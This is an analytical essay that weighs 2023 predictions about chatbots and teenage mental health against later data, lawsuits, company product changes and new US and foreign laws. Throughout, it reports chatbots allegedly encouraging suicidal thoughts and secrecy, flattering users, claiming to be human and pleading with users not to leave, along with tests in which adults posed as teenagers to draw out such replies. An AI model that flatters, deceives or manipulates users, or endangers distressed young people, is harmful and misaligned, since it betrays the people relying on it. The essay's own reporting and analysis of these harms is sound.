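Youth suicide rates also fell between 2021 and 2024. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports declines at ages 10 to 14, 15 to 19 and 20 to 24, with the rate for the whole group falling from about 11 to 9.7 per 100,000. This reversed only a small part of an earlier rise. *Notes from the Field*, a CDC report, gives a 62% increase at these ages between 2007 and 2021.

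The decline was almost entirely among boys and young men, while the rate among girls and young women did not change significantly. *Girls' suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds* (Williams, 2026) reports that the rate for girls in this age group more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024. A critic could point out that girls are also more likely than boys to ask chatbots for mental health advice.

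The argument that chatbots are holding back girls' recovery is fair but weak. Most of the rise among young girls came before chatbots existed. If chatbots were holding back girls' recovery, emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts should also have fallen less among girls than boys. Instead, between 2021 and 2025 their share of emergency visits fell by 22.3% among teenage girls and 8.9% among teenage boys.

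The newest figures on suicide deaths cover all ages. In July 2026, *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported 48,789 suicides in 2025, slightly fewer than the 48,824 in 2024. Two months later, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total nearly 250 above that of 2024. The two reports probably differ because officials take months to investigate some deaths, so early counts tend to grow. An increase of half a percent among Americans of all ages doesn't establish whether suicides rose among teenagers.

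These figures are all American, but Haidt argues that the epidemic affected many countries. In England, an official survey found that 20.3% of children aged 8 to 16 probably had a mental disorder in 2023, with no significant change from 2022. That was too soon after chatbots arrived to test the prediction. The verdict on Haidt and Schmidt therefore applies only to the United States, and other countries may differ.

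### How much harm a falling trend could hide

National figures are good at detecting changes that affect most teenagers, but they can easily miss harm to a few. Suppose that one teenager in ten regularly confides in a chatbot and that this raises their risk of a major depressive episode by 26%, the full unexplained difference in the Ontario survey. The national rate in 2025 would then be 15.1% instead of about 14.7%.

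That difference would be too small to detect in a survey with a margin of error of about one point, but it would mean nearly 100,000 more American teenagers with depression in a single year. The falling trend therefore should not reassure anyone worried about a small group of heavy users, and it is compatible with every death and injury that families have alleged.

By the same arithmetic, the harm from confiding in chatbots would have to be extreme to stand out. Chatbots would have had to cause depression in more than half of the teenagers who regularly confided in them to cancel the fall of 5.7 percentage points since 2021.

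Haidt and Schmidt instead expected AI to affect teenagers through social media, which most of them use, so a large effect should have shown up in the national figures. But depression might have fallen further without AI if other changes were reducing it by more than AI was increasing it. Recovery from the pandemic may be one such change. More than a quarter of teenagers also received mental health treatment in 2025, and calls and messages to the national crisis line kept growing. Many states restricted phones in schools, partly because of Haidt's own campaign.

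Perhaps it would, but too many things changed in those years to tell from a national trend which of them mattered. An optimist could use the same figures to argue, no more convincingly, that chatbots caused the improvement. Teenagers got better as they took up chatbots, while emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts became more common among adults over 25, who probably confide in chatbots less.

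### Haidt and Schmidt's score

Taken literally, Haidt and Schmidt's prediction was wrong for the years up to 2025. They called the threat imminent, and Haidt urged readers to act "this year" to protect children. Two and a half years later, the epidemic that AI was supposed to accelerate had receded on every main measure. Because "imminent" implies a rough deadline, which has passed, the prediction can't be judged "not yet", as an undated one could be.

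They gave no probability, so their prediction can't be scored exactly. If we read their tone as 80% confidence that teenagers' mental health would be visibly worse by 2025, their Brier score is 0.64, which is poor. If they meant only that AI would leave teenagers worse off than they would otherwise have been, the prediction can't be scored with these figures. That weaker claim may be true, but most readers would not take an accelerating epidemic to mean that.

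Haidt is no less worried than before. *Parenting in an AI revolution*, a Brookings podcast episode from October 2026, presents him as seeing AI as the largest disrupter of childhood so far. Mattingly's *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids* also quotes him as telling *USA Today* that AI will "take all the pathways of harm from social media and multiply them". This prediction, too, has no date or number. The CDC runs its high school survey every two years, and the next is due in 2027. If AI is multiplying the harm from social media, the share of pupils with persistent sadness should by then be well above 33%.

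## How companies, regulators and legislators responded

Governments regulated chatbots for young users, but too late for most of the teenagers in the lawsuits. Two European data regulators acted in 2023. American states began in 2025, after the first deaths had become public, and their strictest laws don't take effect until 2027. Congress has voted on several bills but hasn't enacted any.

Leventov expected AI partners to be hard to regulate once millions of people used them, while Melugin wanted to give companies time to respond before regulation. Senator Bennet told Axios (2023) that "we will all be dead before Congress does a good job" of regulating the technology.

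### The first year

Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop operating in the country on 2 February 2023, before anyone had published a conversation with My AI. In May 2025 the authority announced that it had fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million, and noted that an appeal was pending. Luka had an age check by then, but the authority's technical tests found it deficient in several respects.

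Bennet had no power to compel the five companies he wrote to in March 2023. He told Axios that some companies described new internal procedures, which he found unconvincing, and others admitted that they needed outsiders to look at their work. He remained "completely unpersuaded" that the industry knew how AI would affect children.

*Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an unusually detailed account of how Snap assessed its chatbot's risks to teenagers. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first formal assessment of the risks to users' data is dated 24 February, three days before it released My AI to subscribers. Until Snap opened the chatbot to everyone in April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

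The first four versions of the assessment appeared to conclude that My AI posed a high risk to users of that age unless Snap took steps to reduce it. Snap later said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this conclusion by mistake, and the regulator accepted the explanation. Even on Snap's account, the mistake stayed in four versions written over three months.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice proposing an order that would have stopped Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until the company produced an adequate assessment. ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) quotes the commissioner's provisional view that there had been a "worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children. A Snap spokeswoman told The Independent that My AI had gone through a "robust legal and privacy review".

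Snap delivered a fifth assessment on 22 November, with a specific analysis of the risks to teenagers. The ICO found that this assessment complied with the law and closed the case in May 2024 without a final order. It called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). But the investigation covered how Snap assessed risks to personal data, and the ICO made no finding on whether My AI had stopped giving teenagers dangerous advice.

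### What the companies changed

Companies made most of their large product changes from autumn 2025 onwards, after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Reuters published Meta's internal rules.

On 29 September OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from how they used their accounts and giving those who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted version. It had said nearly three years earlier, in April 2023, that it was looking into ways to verify ages.

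The alerts may not be reliable. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. This is a blog's account of a very small test, so it can't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that parents shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well.

Character.AI restricted young users the most. In October 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours a day, and in late November it ended their open-ended chats with characters. These changes came a year after Megan Garcia sued the company and two years after Juliana Peralta's death. Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

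Melugin's prediction that companies would respond to problems was therefore correct, though they made their biggest changes after lawsuits and damaging news reports, long after the warnings of 2023. If the prediction also meant that the responses would work, the simulated conversations of 2026 are evidence against it, since chatbots still failed many safety checks.

### State laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they measured and limited harm to children. The FTC was gathering information for a study, so the orders did not require anyone to change a product. A year later, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a separate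 FTC investigation into AI risks more broadly.

State legislators moved faster. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. The best known of these laws is California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October. It requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to follow a protocol when users mention suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

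Those three duties were easy to escape, because a company that never asks its users' ages may not know that any of them are minors. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, describe a Connecticut law that uses a test similar to the one in the vetoed bill. They counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Three of the laws were in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, such as limits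 on features that reward children for staying longer.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a second California law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it closes the gap over age by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit children must assess a new chatbot's risks before release and submit to independent audits. They must also keep push notifications and the chatbot's lasting memory of conversations off by default.

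The rule on memory addresses one way that teenagers become attached to chatbots. It could also make chatbots less safe, because a chatbot with no record that a teenager mentioned suicide a few days earlier may misinterpret a later question. That risk will depend largely on whether companies may still keep short safety notes like those OpenAI introduced in 2026.

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what chatbots do in conversation. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the banned behaviour includes claiming to be a real person, encouraging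 secrecy and using flattery. The ban on flattery makes some sycophancy towards children illegal. The law defines chatbots broadly enough to cover many general-purpose assistants as well as companions.

### Congress and other countries

Both parties in Congress say they want to protect children online, but the House and Senate disagree about how. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for an online safety package that includes rules for chatbots. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential. This duty would require technology companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

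In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own bills. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that they would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. By the end of October the House and Senate had not agreed on a law, and President Trump had warned the states not to regulate AI themselves.

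Governments elsewhere have relied largely on broader laws. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, and in February 2026 the government promised to extend it to the rest.

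Since March 2026, Australian industry codes enforceable by the online safety regulator have required companion services to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a person to take over a conversation when a user mentions suicide.

### Objections to the rules

To treat children differently, a company has to check the age of all its users, including adults. Under Adam's Law, a phone's operating system will often send an app the user's age bracket. For chatbots on the web, California's proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation or government identification, and would no longer accept a birth date that the user types in. New York's law limits the intrusion somewhat. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer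 at least one method that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data after the check.

Parental alerts create a different privacy problem. Most of the young people in McBain's second survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. An alert could save the life of one of them, but it could also lead others to stop confiding or to use an app that doesn't tell parents. If a child is being abused at home, the alert may go to the abuser. Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam's Law requires companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but Eichen and Leong write that a company may instead offer the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

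Companies can also lose control of what teenagers tell them. Brinsa reports that one bidder for the bankrupt Character.AI offered $10 million for a package including users' chat histories, provided nobody had to ask those users for permission again.

Free speech may be the biggest legal obstacle to these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that mandatory notices during conversations could count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. New York's ban on flattery looks more vulnerable to a challenge than California's rule on notifications, because a court would have to judge what the chatbot wrote. If a chatbot praised a pupil's essay, for example, the court might have to decide whether the praise was flattery or a fair assessment. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories were broad or undefined, and questioned "where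 ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The rules may also take support away from isolated teenagers. When Character.AI restricted its young users, some wrote on forums about "losing the only 'person' who listens", according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Their grief is evidence that the chatbots mattered to them, but it could also be a sign of dependence. No published study seems to have followed these teenagers to see whether they turned to friends, to ChatGPT or to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

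Adam's Law could make such losses more common. A company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties and mainly has to check ages. Some companies may decide that teenagers bring in too little money to justify the audits. In tests, general-purpose assistants were mostly safer than companion chatbots, so if the law leads companies to bar teenagers from the assistants, some teenagers might switch to less safe products.

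In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective social media measures such as age verification and bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These would intrude less on adults, but parental controls help only children whose parents use them, and many of the teenagers most likely to confide in a chatbot have poor relationships at home.

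### From warning to rule

The first specific public warning about chatbot harms to minors was Harris's tweet of 10 March 2023. The table shows the number of months from that date until the main American rules take effect.

| Rule | In force | Months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | 32 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; respond to signs of self-harm |
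| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | 34 | Also break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| New York's second law | January 2027 | 46 | Twelve banned categories of features for minors and users of unchecked age |
| Adam's Law, most duties | July 2027 | 52 | Age checks or child protections for everyone; risk assessments; audits |

A different definition of "rule" would change the result. Italy's order against Replika came five weeks before the tweet, but it applied to one company in one country. The European Union's ban on exploiting a person's age took effect 23 months after the tweet, though it was not specific to chatbots. Utah regulated mental health chatbots after 26 months.

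The response to social media took much longer. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" among teenagers. Britain's code on how online services must treat children's data, one of the first binding rules of this kind, took full effect more than ten years later, in September 2021. Newsom signed California's law against addictive social media features for under-16s on the same day as Adam's Law. That was 15 years after the paediatricians' warning and three and a half years after Harris's. The starting points are debatable, but no reasonable choice would close a gap that large.

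Legislators acted faster on chatbots than on social media, partly because they could reuse their earlier work. For web users, Adam's Law uses the age-checking standard from a 2024 California law on social media. Many politicians also regretted having waited to act on social media. Bennet told Axios that the country had "run the experiment" of social media algorithms without understanding what they did to children. Congress still moves slowly, however. Two senators reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act on 2 May 2023, the day that interview appeared, and a Senate committee was still voting on it more than three years later.

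Leventov's prediction that chatbots' popularity would prevent regulation looks mostly wrong for minors. Chatbots had many millions of users by 2026, yet legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). OpenAI also supported one bill, Adam's Law. But Leventov was mainly worried about young adults, and hardly any legislators have tried to restrict their access to AI partners, so his prediction is still untested for adults. Bennet's prediction can't be resolved because nobody can say what would count as a "good job", though he was right to expect little from Congress soon.

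A prediction that nothing would be done in time would have been largely correct. Four of the five teenagers in the lawsuits died before New York's first law took effect. The fifth, Mathias Habib, was from Lebanon, so laws written to protect residents of American states did not cover him. Emma Doe's family lives in North Carolina, which is not among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list.

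Enacting rules sooner might not have prevented the deaths. The first laws mainly require a notice that the chatbot is AI and a referral to a crisis service. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a legal duty to refer him would have added little. The later laws deal more directly with the alleged causes, such as flattery and secrecy, but it is too early to know whether they work.

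### Whether the warnings prevented harm

Snap changed My AI after the two tests of March 2023, and none of the five deaths in the lawsuits involves the chatbot. The changes may have prevented the harm that early warnings predicted, which would make those warnings look false.

There is some evidence that the pressure improved My AI. By November 2023, Snap no longer relied only on the birth date a user had given. It also inferred an age and used the lower of the two. Certain messages also triggered vetted self-help resources. But Snap had also given My AI summaries of past conversations so that it could remember facts about users, which made it more like the chatbots that later caused concern.

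The lack of a known death is only weak evidence that these changes worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unchanged My AI had a 20% chance of being linked to a minor's death by 2026, and that effective repairs would have cut this to 5%. There would be no linked death 80% of the time without effective repairs and 95% of the time with them. Someone who began with even odds that the repairs worked should now put the chance at only about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). The same reasoning applies to any harm that was unlikely in the first place.

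Bennet's letter went to OpenAI and Google as well as Snap, yet three of the deaths involve ChatGPT and Emma Doe's family blames Gemini, so a public warning alone evidently wasn't enough. Snap also faced a regulator that could have stopped My AI in Britain, and it rewrote its risk assessment within seven weeks of the preliminary notice. Luka faced a regulator too, but its age check was still poor two years later.

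Character.AI, whose app is involved in the other two deaths, faced neither kind of scrutiny in 2023. This is consistent with scrutiny protecting users, but the app's long role-play sessions probably mattered more. A fair test of whether scrutiny helped would have given My AI the same prompts before and after each fix, but no one seems to have published one.

The timing suggests that deaths and court cases did more to change the law than the warnings of 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the bills of 2026 closely follow the complaints in those cases, and California named its strictest chatbot law after a boy who had died. The warnings may also have helped by giving legislators a description of the problem before the lawsuits were filed.

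## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

People who forecast well in one field can be badly wrong in another. Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that Eric Schmidt was one of the few people in 2025 who expected AI to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Gary Marcus called that "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus did better on chatbots and young people. He expected a death linked to a chatbot in 2023, and one became public that March. Schmidt and Haidt expected teenage mental illness to rise faster, but it declined.

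A forecaster's good reputation is a weak reason to believe their next prediction, and the reasoning behind the prediction is a better basis for judging it. Cal Newport argues in *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?* that because Haidt was "so prescient" about smartphones, people should presumably take his worries about chatbots seriously. That may be a reason to hear Haidt out, but his earlier forecast about AI has already failed in the United States.

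### The verdicts

The table leaves out warnings that no event could prove false, such as Senator Bennet's. In the causal-link column, 2 means the chatbot's words are on record, 3 means experts judged that the chatbot contributed, and 4 means a formal finding, which no claim has reached. "Tests" means the evidence comes from experiments or simulated users, and a dash means the claim doesn't depend on a causal link. The last column gives the confidence in the verdict.

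| Who | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | A death will be publicly tied to a chatbot in 2023 | True | 2, arguably 3 | High |
| Marcus | Perhaps hundreds or thousands more incidents | Not yet; dozens of deaths known | Varies | Medium |
| Marcus | Liability suits will come only after the harm | True | – | High |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Users will trust chatbots too much because they seem human | Probably true | 2 | Medium |
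| Ginder | Chatbots will give false advice | True | Tests | High |
| Hamlet | Chatbots will confirm a low teenager's beliefs | True of chatbots; harm to teenagers unproven | 2 | Medium |
| Harris | Repairs will not cover every conversation | True | Tests | High |
| Harris and Raskin | Companies will compete for the closest place in users' lives | Largely true | Tests | Medium |
| Haidt and Schmidt | AI will speed up teenage mental illness | False in the US up to 2025 | None | High |
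| Leventov | AI partners will have lifelike faces, natural voices and long memories | True | – | High |
| Leventov | AI partners will be a huge blow to society | Not resolvable | – | High |
| Leventov | AI partners will be hard to regulate once popular | Mostly false for minors | – | Medium |
| Sotala | Chatbots will sit beside human relationships | Mostly true so far for adults | – | Low |
| The Irish Times | Most teenagers will use My AI like a search engine | True if extended to all chatbots | – | Medium |
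| Andreessen | Every child will have a loving AI tutor | Not yet | – | High |
| Melugin | Companies will respond to problems | True, if the responses need not work | – | High |
| Manifold traders | 350,000 Americans will use an AI therapist or coach monthly in 2028 | On course, if ChatGPT counts | – | Medium |

Andreessen's claim is still far from coming true. Many teenagers get help with schoolwork from chatbots, but that is not the same as having a tutor who stays with them for years. Many of the claims that did come true were easy to get right, so the table overstates the forecasters' skill.

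### Many users and rare failures

Marcus reasoned from scale, arguing that if an enormous number of people confide in a program that doesn't understand human psychology, some of them will be in danger and some of the replies will be bad. He also answered the objection that people have killed themselves after reading books. He said other causes of death are no reason to ignore this one, just as nobody gives up on seat belts because some people die in cars anyway.

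This reasoning led him to predict the correct year for a death linked to a chatbot. But a reader of his post pointed to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides, and asked what the chatbot had done that the novel had not. Reasoning from scale doesn't help answer that question, because any product with enough users will eventually have a death linked to it, whether or not it is harmful.

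Reasoning from the number of users has also led Marcus to predict too many incidents, at least so far. To get from millions of users to hundreds of incidents, a forecaster has to know how often chatbots fail dangerously and how many of those failures become public. In 2023, nobody outside the companies knew the first figure, and nobody knew the second. The public has heard of far fewer deaths than would occur among millions of users even if chatbots caused none.

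### What companies earn money from

Harris and Raskin expected companies that depend on users' attention to build attachment. They seem to have been right, since some apps respond with pleas when users try to leave. In 2023 a commenter in the forum discussion *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* called Pierre's death "entirely predictable" because Chai tuned its chatbots for engagement. Another quoted a company profile that mocked AI safety and advised people to "move fast and break stuff". Both commenters wrote after the death, so they were explaining it rather than predicting it.

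Sotala also reasoned from incentives but expected the more wholesome chatbots to win, because users could leave a bad chatbot more easily than they could leave Facebook. This assumed that users would recognise a bad chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI briefly offered a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and thousands of people raved about it.

Sotala later wrote that this had made him more pessimistic. He still thought Facebook was the wrong comparison, because many people disliked Facebook but kept using it. He now worried that a surprisingly large number of people would sincerely believe a sycophantic chatbot was good for them.

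Incentives can also change. Character.AI earned far less than it spent and needed every user it could get, but it still ended open-ended chats for teenagers after the lawsuits. A forecaster who considered only the money to be made from users' attention would not have predicted that.

### The comparison with social media

Harris and Raskin took their argument about incentives from social media, where it had already been tested. By 2026 state governments were making similar allegations about chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix find that the October suits against OpenAI echo those against Meta in claiming that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that this legal approach had won $942 million from Meta, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with eight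 in October's suits.

The same comparison led Haidt and Schmidt to expect that AI would reach teenagers mainly through social media, but most teenagers who talked to chatbots used ChatGPT. Their premise about social media may also have been wrong. RAND's *Adolescent Depression Trend Reversed as Share Receiving Treatment Increased* (2026) describes a study that found depression fell between 2021 and 2024 among both sexes and in every age group from 12 to 17. The study did not identify the causes, but RAND says the fall raises questions about factors blamed for the earlier rise, including social media.

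Leventov drew a different lesson from social media and predicted that governments would act too late to control a popular product. Analogies with past mistakes are less reliable when the people in charge remember them. He was mostly wrong about minors because legislators had drawn the same lesson and acted sooner.

### Posing as a teenager

No other method gave a company as much to work with as early as test accounts did. In March 2023, within two weeks of My AI's launch, Raskin and Fowler had used them to find specific dangerous replies that Snap could check and try to prevent. They didn't need a theory of teenage psychology or of business to do this.

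The same tests drew attention to the wrong product and to failures that appear quickly. An adult who poses as a 13-year-old for an afternoon doesn't become attached to the chatbot, and so can't observe the effects of attachment.

Forecasters could have learned more from existing users than from any test account about how teenagers would react to losing a chatbot. In early 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play for everyone, and Marcus pointed out in *Don't Go Breaking My Heart* that some users get quite attached to their chatbots. Nearly three years later, some teenagers grieved when Character.AI ended their chats.

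### Extending existing technology

Leventov listed features he predicted AI partners would have within two or three years, by 2025 or 2026. He reasoned that these features needed only ordinary engineering, since the language models, voices and image generators already existed. He was less sure about video.

| Feature | Leventov's view in 2023 | Products of 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
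| Natural voice that suits the mood | Very likely | ChatGPT's voice mode responds to a speaker's tone | True |
| Memory lasting weeks, with unprompted questions | Very likely | ChatGPT remembers earlier chats; Meta AI returned to a tester's suicide plans unprompted | True |
| Portraits that look like real photographs | Very likely | Image generators make them routinely | True |
| Adjustable personality | Very likely | Common in companion apps | True, but largely possible in 2023 |
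| Admits to being an AI when asked | Very likely | A character in a test claimed to be "100% real" | False for at least one app |
| Human-level emotional intelligence | Very likely | Chatbots missed about half of indirect signs of suicide risk in simulations | Doubtful |
| Realistic video longer than a few seconds | Unsure | OpenAI's Sora 2 makes clips of ten seconds or more | Arrived |
| Live video chat | Unsure | Grok's animated companions talk live but look like cartoons | Partly arrived |

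Leventov's average Brier score is about 0.18 on five of his predictions, leaving out the doubtful one and taking "very high probability" to mean 95%. That is better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% each time. He was right about what engineers could build, and nearly all of the error in his score comes from his expectation that companions would be honest when asked.

A reader of Sotala's essay expected chatbots with live audio and video to take five to ten years, but live voice conversations arrived in less than two.

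Extrapolating from current technology works less well for predicting how people will behave. Raskin correctly predicted convincing fakes, but people did not stop trusting recordings as he had predicted they would. Leventov listed the features correctly, but that doesn't show he was right about fewer couples and births, which no study of chatbots has yet measured.

### The vulnerability of adolescents

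Bennet expected chatbots to harm teenagers more than adults, partly because many teenagers were already unwell. This kind of reasoning correctly predicted that lonely and distressed teenagers would confide in chatbots more than other teenagers. Teenagers also remain more anxious than adults. Nearly one in five American adolescents had recently had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety, compared with about 7% of adults, according to Shastri (2026) in *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use*.

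But no one has shown that chatbots harm a larger share of teenage users than of adult users. The first death publicly linked to a chatbot was that of a man in his thirties, and many of the people suing OpenAI are adults or the families of adults.

The argument was more clearly misleading about the trend. In September 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described major depressive episodes as "now common" among adolescents, citing the 2021 figure of more than 20%. Bennet's figure for sadness among girls was also from 2021. Results tend to improve after an unusually bad year even if nobody does anything, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Teenagers' vulnerability was a good reason to protect them from chatbots, but it couldn't show whether their mental health was about to get worse.

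### Benefits to the average user

Most of the hopeful predictions started from a person who benefits from a chatbot, such as a pupil who uses it as a patient tutor or a lonely man who uses it as a sympathetic listener. This reasoning predicted ordinary use fairly well. Most teenagers used chatbots for information and schoolwork, and most of those who asked for advice when they felt low said it helped.

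Trying a chatbot was a poor guide to how it would behave in rare cases. In the forum discussion of the Belgian death, one commenter argued that OpenAI's standard techniques were enough to stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, and blamed Chai and the group that made its underlying model for leaving such safeguards out. Anyone who had tried ChatGPT in 2023 might have agreed, because it usually gave sensible replies. Families have since alleged that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

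According to Psychiatric Times, OpenAI did not expect so many people to use ChatGPT as a psychotherapist. If so, it was also wrong about the average user.

Optimists and pessimists often made compatible predictions. If a chatbot comforted 999 teenagers and endangered one, both sides would be right. For their predictions to conflict, they would have needed to say how many teenagers they expected chatbots to comfort and how many to endanger.

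### A few severe cases or a whole generation

Forecasts that some severe cases would occur have held up better than the forecast of harm to a whole generation. This is the clearest pattern in the record, but it rests on very little evidence. Marcus's forecast of a death in 2023 is the only dated forecast of a severe case, and Haidt and Schmidt's claim is the only one about a generation that is specific enough to mark false.

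A prediction that a death somewhere will be linked to a chatbot is also easier to confirm than a prediction about a generation. One case is enough, and without a deadline the prediction can never be proven wrong, whereas a prediction about a generation is correct only if the average teenager changes.

The predictions also require different evidence. A prediction that a death will be linked to a chatbot can come true even if the chatbot didn't cause the death. If a link were enough for Haidt and Schmidt's prediction too, they could cite the Ontario survey, which linked confiding in chatbots to emotional problems. But they predicted an accelerating epidemic, and the fact that unhappy pupils use chatbots isn't evidence of one.

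Other results also count against these forecasts. Shastri reports that trends among young adults aged 18 to 25 were as favourable as those among adolescents, although young adults are more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice. RAND found that the share of depressed teenagers who received treatment rose from 41.8% in 2021 to 52.2% in 2024, but the total number treated fell because fewer teenagers were depressed. This weakens the argument that better treatment hid the harm.

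RAND adds that the improvement also casts doubt on the expectation that the pandemic would do lasting damage to adolescents' mental health. Like the forecasts about chatbots, that one was plausible, concerned a whole generation, and was made in a bad year.

A correct forecast deserves more credit when other people would have thought the outcome less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that by May 2023 a well-informed person would have given a 90% chance that a minor's death would be publicly linked to a chatbot by the end of 2026. Someone who gave 99% would have improved on that person's Brier score by only about 0.01. Now suppose most people gave a 30% chance that American teenagers' mental health would be clearly better by 2025. Nobody in the table forecast that improvement, but someone who gave it a 70% chance would have improved on most people's score by 0.40, about forty times as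 much.

Marcus deserves more credit than the first of these examples suggests, because he made his prediction in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A few months later, in *Don't Go Breaking My Heart*, he recalled that it had felt "speculative, but plausible". That sounds closer to 50% than to 80 or 90%. If he meant 50%, he scores 0.25, where lower is better, while someone who thought the chance was 20% would have scored 0.64.

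### Experts, past alarms and AI forecasts

Research on forecasting gives some reason to expect these results. Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected analysts disagreed about the cold war. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of expert forecasts over about two decades. On average the experts did little better than guessing, and simple rules such as extending a trend beat them. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst. In later tournaments, practised amateurs who started from base rates and often revised their estimates did much better.

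Haidt and Schmidt's forecast looks like the kind that did badly in Tetlock's research, because they applied one theory of teenage distress to a new product. A forecaster who started with base rates would have asked how often a new technology had visibly changed national depression rates within two or three years, and would probably have been less confident.

Past alarms over new media are another source of base rates. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The country had gone from 6,000 radios in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. People had similar fears about novels before radio and about television after it. Orben argues that researchers treat each technology as unrelated to the last, so they start almost from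 nothing and their answers come too late to guide policy.

Adults may also fear whatever is new to them. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Everyone who published a warning about chatbots in 2023 had grown up without anything like ChatGPT. Many of them would probably have worried whether or not the danger was real, so the amount of alarm that spring was weak evidence of danger.

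The history of alarm over new media is stronger evidence against forecasts about a whole generation than against warnings about particular cases. The advice that Snapchat's My AI gave to a fictional 13-year-old was bad regardless of the tester's age, and a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply to a child who mentions suicide. The history is also selective, because people remember an alarm as a panic only if it later looked foolish.

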